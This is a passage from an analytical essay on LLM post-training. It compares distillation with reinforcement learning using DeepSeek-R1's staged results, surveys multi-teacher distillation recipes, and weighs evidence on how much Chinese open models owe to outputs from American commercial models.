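DeepSeek also compared distillation with reinforcement learning on the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. It trained one copy with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science problems, and the other with only SFT on about 800,000 examples from DeepSeek-R1's development. The figures are percentages.

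| Test | Reinforcement learning | SFT on R1's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| AIME 2024, vote over 64 attempts | 60.0 | 83.3 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 |

The distilled model did better than the reinforcement-learned model on every test. On AIME, it was more accurate with a single attempt than the reinforcement-learned model was with a vote over 64 attempts, so inconsistency alone does not explain the reinforcement-learned model's lower scores.

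This comparison changed both the source of the training text and the training procedure. A third run could have helped separate their effects by applying SFT to the reinforcement-learned model's own correct answers. In Kim and colleagues' experiments with much smaller models, this kind of SFT passed on nearly all the benefit of reinforcement learning. If the same held here, the third model would have scored about 47% on AIME, and most of the 25.6-point gap would be due to the teacher's text.

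The result may also depend on the base model. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that early attempts at reinforcement learning with 7-billion- and 16-billion-parameter models led to longer, repetitive answers and no meaningful improvement on AIME. Larger models did improve. A base model that produced more correct solutions to learn from might have narrowed the gap at 32 billion parameters too.

DeepSeek calls distillation economical, but its comparison of the two 32B models leaves out the cost of training the teacher, R1, which has 671 billion parameters. R1's predecessor, R1-Zero, generated about 5.3 million responses during reinforcement learning (512 in each of 10,400 steps), and R1 then went through further training of its own.

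How much the teacher's training compute matters depends on the number of students. Suppose that training the teacher takes 100 units of compute, SFT on its outputs takes 1 unit per student, and direct reinforcement learning takes 20 units per student. Training one student then takes 101 units by distillation and 20 by reinforcement learning. For six students, the number DeepSeek trained, the totals are 106 and 120. The teacher is also a product in its own right, so attributing all of its compute to the students would be as misleading as leaving it out.

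### How R1 acquired its abilities

The teacher's training alternated between reinforcement learning and SFT. *DeepSeek-R1* gives results after each stage, which is unusually detailed reporting for a model of this size. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses general requests and measures how often a judging model chooses the tested model's responses.

| Version | Latest training | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
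|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on the base model | 77.9 | 50.0 | 24.7 |
| R1-Dev1 | SFT on a few thousand examples | 59.0 | 57.5 | 50.1 |
| R1-Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 63.5 | 55.8 |
| R1-Dev3 | SFT on about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 64.6 | 62.1 |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general requests | 79.8 | 65.9 | 87.6 |

R1-Zero is a separate model from the four versions below it, but all five came from the same base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. To make the examples for R1-Dev1, DeepSeek sampled solutions from R1-Zero and kept the correct and readable ones. Human annotators and another DeepSeek model then rewrote them in a more natural style.

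At the start of R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, the model solved 15.6% of AIME problems. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a few thousand examples brought R1-Dev1 to 59.0%. The reasoning in those examples came from R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, so attributing each gain to the training stage where it appeared would overstate SFT's contribution.

DeepSeek describes the 32B student's training examples as R1's outputs, but about 600,000 of the 800,000 were reasoning examples sampled after the first round of reinforcement learning, apparently from R1-Dev2. That version scored 74.0% on AIME and the student scored 72.6%, so the student nearly matched the model that generated its reasoning examples, at least on this test.

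R1's extra training stages made little difference in competition mathematics. R1-Zero, which had no SFT, scored within two points of R1 on AIME. The stages helped much more in programming and on general requests, where R1-Zero's answers were often hard to read or mixed languages.

### Several specialised teachers

Post-training recipes have since become more complicated. Interconnects AI's *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, from June 2026, claims that they changed more in the past year than in the previous three. One reason is that training a model in one subject can damage its abilities in another, so developers now often train a separate specialist model for each subject and combine them afterwards.

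The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes three stages:

1. SFT gives the model a general foundation.
2. Copies of the model become specialists, most of them through reinforcement learning in a single domain.
3. One student answers problems from all the domains, and the specialist for each domain scores the student's tokens.

The last stage is on-policy distillation with several teachers. According to the report, the student matched or exceeded the strongest teacher in most domains.

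A later version, MiMo-V2.5, adds a reward for the outcome. As *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) explains, the training signal for token $t$ of response $i$ is

$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \hat{A}^{\text{OPD}}_{i,t} + \alpha\,\hat{A}^{\text{ORM}}_{i,t},$$

where the first term comes from the teacher's score for the token, the second from a reward for the whole response, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second. If the teacher's term is −0.6, the outcome term is +2 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the total is +0.4, and training makes the token more likely despite the teacher's low score. This allows the student to improve beyond its teachers. It also means that an improvement could come from either source. One of the teachers can be a frozen copy of the student, which keeps the student from drifting on problems where the other teachers' guidance would be unfamiliar.

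Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reviews technical reports from other developers who use variations on this recipe. DeepSeek-V4 also combines specialists trained with SFT and reinforcement learning. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra has more than ten teachers. Zhipu AI's GLM-5 uses an earlier version of itself as a teacher to recover abilities that later reinforcement learning had weakened. Cursor, which makes programming tools, trains Composer 2.5 to behave without a hint as it does with one.

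The teachers in these pipelines are usually the same size as the student and come from the same base model. Distillation then transfers the gains from reinforcement learning between versions of the same model, so "distillation" in a 2026 technical report doesn't imply that the model learned from a stronger one.

The final scores don't show whether the specialists needed to grade the student's own attempts. VESSL AI, an AI infrastructure company, quotes one comparison of ways to combine specialists on its blog. On-policy distillation scored 0.937 on a task, compared with 0.328 for a simple average of the specialists' weights and 0.857 for a more refined merge. But merging weights involves no training on examples. A closer equivalent of the filtered-output control would be SFT on the specialists' pooled correct solutions, with the same problems and a similar amount of compute.

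Researchers are still working out how to use several teachers together. Usually, only the mathematics specialist scores a mathematics response, even if the other teachers could give useful guidance. *Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision* (2026) has several teachers score the same text and uses their agreement to weight each token. The student's results then depend on both the teachers and the rule for combining them.

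### How much open models owe to commercial ones

In a dispute over Chinese open models, American companies say that Chinese developers have trained on the outputs of American models, and some commentators credit this with much of China's progress in AI.

The largest published counts come from Anthropic. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from the American think tank SCSP, lists the exchanges with Claude that Anthropic attributes to four companies: at least 28.8 million to Alibaba, 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI has made similar allegations about DeepSeek. Anthropic's counts indicate how much text the companies may have obtained, not how much that text improved their models. One programming task can involve many exchanges, and a developer may discard most of what it collects.

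According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3-Base on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately include OpenAI's outputs in the final phase of pretraining. But the paper acknowledges that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI models, so the base model may have learned from them indirectly. If so, even R1-Zero, which had no SFT, learned partly from another developer's models.

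To test whether reinforcement learning relied on outputs from reasoning models in a model's earlier training data, DeepSeek applied it to Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out before OpenAI's first reasoning model. Qwen2-Math-7B therefore could not have learned from the outputs of publicly available reasoning models, though it may have seen answers from earlier commercial models. After reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version.

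In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (August 2026), Lambert argues that distillation does improve models, but by a shrinking amount. He was replying to the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who had written that distillation now happens during reinforcement learning and is becoming more important. Lambert thinks the strongest commercial models are too expensive to use as teachers at that stage, and that the benefit would be small.

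He expects the main benefit in SFT and late pretraining, where a developer might use around a million prompts with good responses. The benefit should be greatest when a model is first trained in a new field. His example is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American models are far ahead. The developer then still has to generate and filter more data and do extensive reinforcement learning. As reinforcement learning has grown, the initial SFT accounts for a smaller share of the final performance.

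Lambert also points out that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, as OpenThoughts found, so a developer may do as well with an open model. He thinks Claude Fable 5 came out too late to have affected GLM-5.2 or Moonshot's Kimi K3.

His argument about stages is plausible, but he gives no measurements, and a stage that contributes a small share of the improvement can still be important. Suppose SFT on a commercial model's outputs raises a score from 20 to 30, and reinforcement learning then raises it to 70. SFT accounts for only 10 of the 50 points gained. But if reinforcement learning alone would have reached only 50, skipping SFT would lower the final score by 20 points. Gandhi and colleagues saw a similar effect in Llama-3.2-3B, which gained far more from reinforcement learning after a short round of SFT on Claude's solutions. R1-Zero's AIME score suggests that a strong base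 model depends less on such a start.

His view that the sample counts were very small fits DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges better than Alibaba's 28.8 million. Alibaba's exchanges could matter a good deal, depending on how many it used for training.

Benchmark results alone cannot separate the effects of distillation from those of better engineering, as SCSP accepts. On an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks, SCSP puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at roughly 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. Most of the narrowing therefore came before the activity that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, which took place from April to June 2026. Earlier distillation could have contributed, but so could better engineering.

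Differences in computing power are also hard to interpret. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Any performance that the smaller budgets cannot explain reflects better algorithms and staff skill as well as any distillation. *America First*, a 2026 newsletter article, argues that Kimi K3 clearly borrows from American models, but also notes that American laboratories now use techniques developed by Chinese ones. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) also describes American developers who build products on Chinese open models, and so start with everything those models have learned.

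Recent estimates of the effect's size are still judgements. *America First* cites a rough estimate by the researcher Gavin Leech of what contributed to Kimi K3, with the caveat that Leech's confidence in it is unknown. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (December 2026) called the influence of distillation on Chinese models "plausibly significant". They single out distillation partly because they think it would be relatively easy to prevent, which doesn't show how much it contributes.

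To measure the effect of training on a commercial model's outputs, researchers would need to train two versions of the same model, one with those outputs and one without, and then put both through the same later stages. *Olmo 3* (2025) is a possible starting point because the training data and intermediate versions of its 7- and 32-billion-parameter models are public, and its recipe draws on OpenThoughts. Researchers could replace the outside teacher's solutions with a commercial model's, or remove them, and then repeat the reinforcement learning. That would measure the effect on Olmo 3, but a model with a stronger base or much more reinforcement learning might respond differently.
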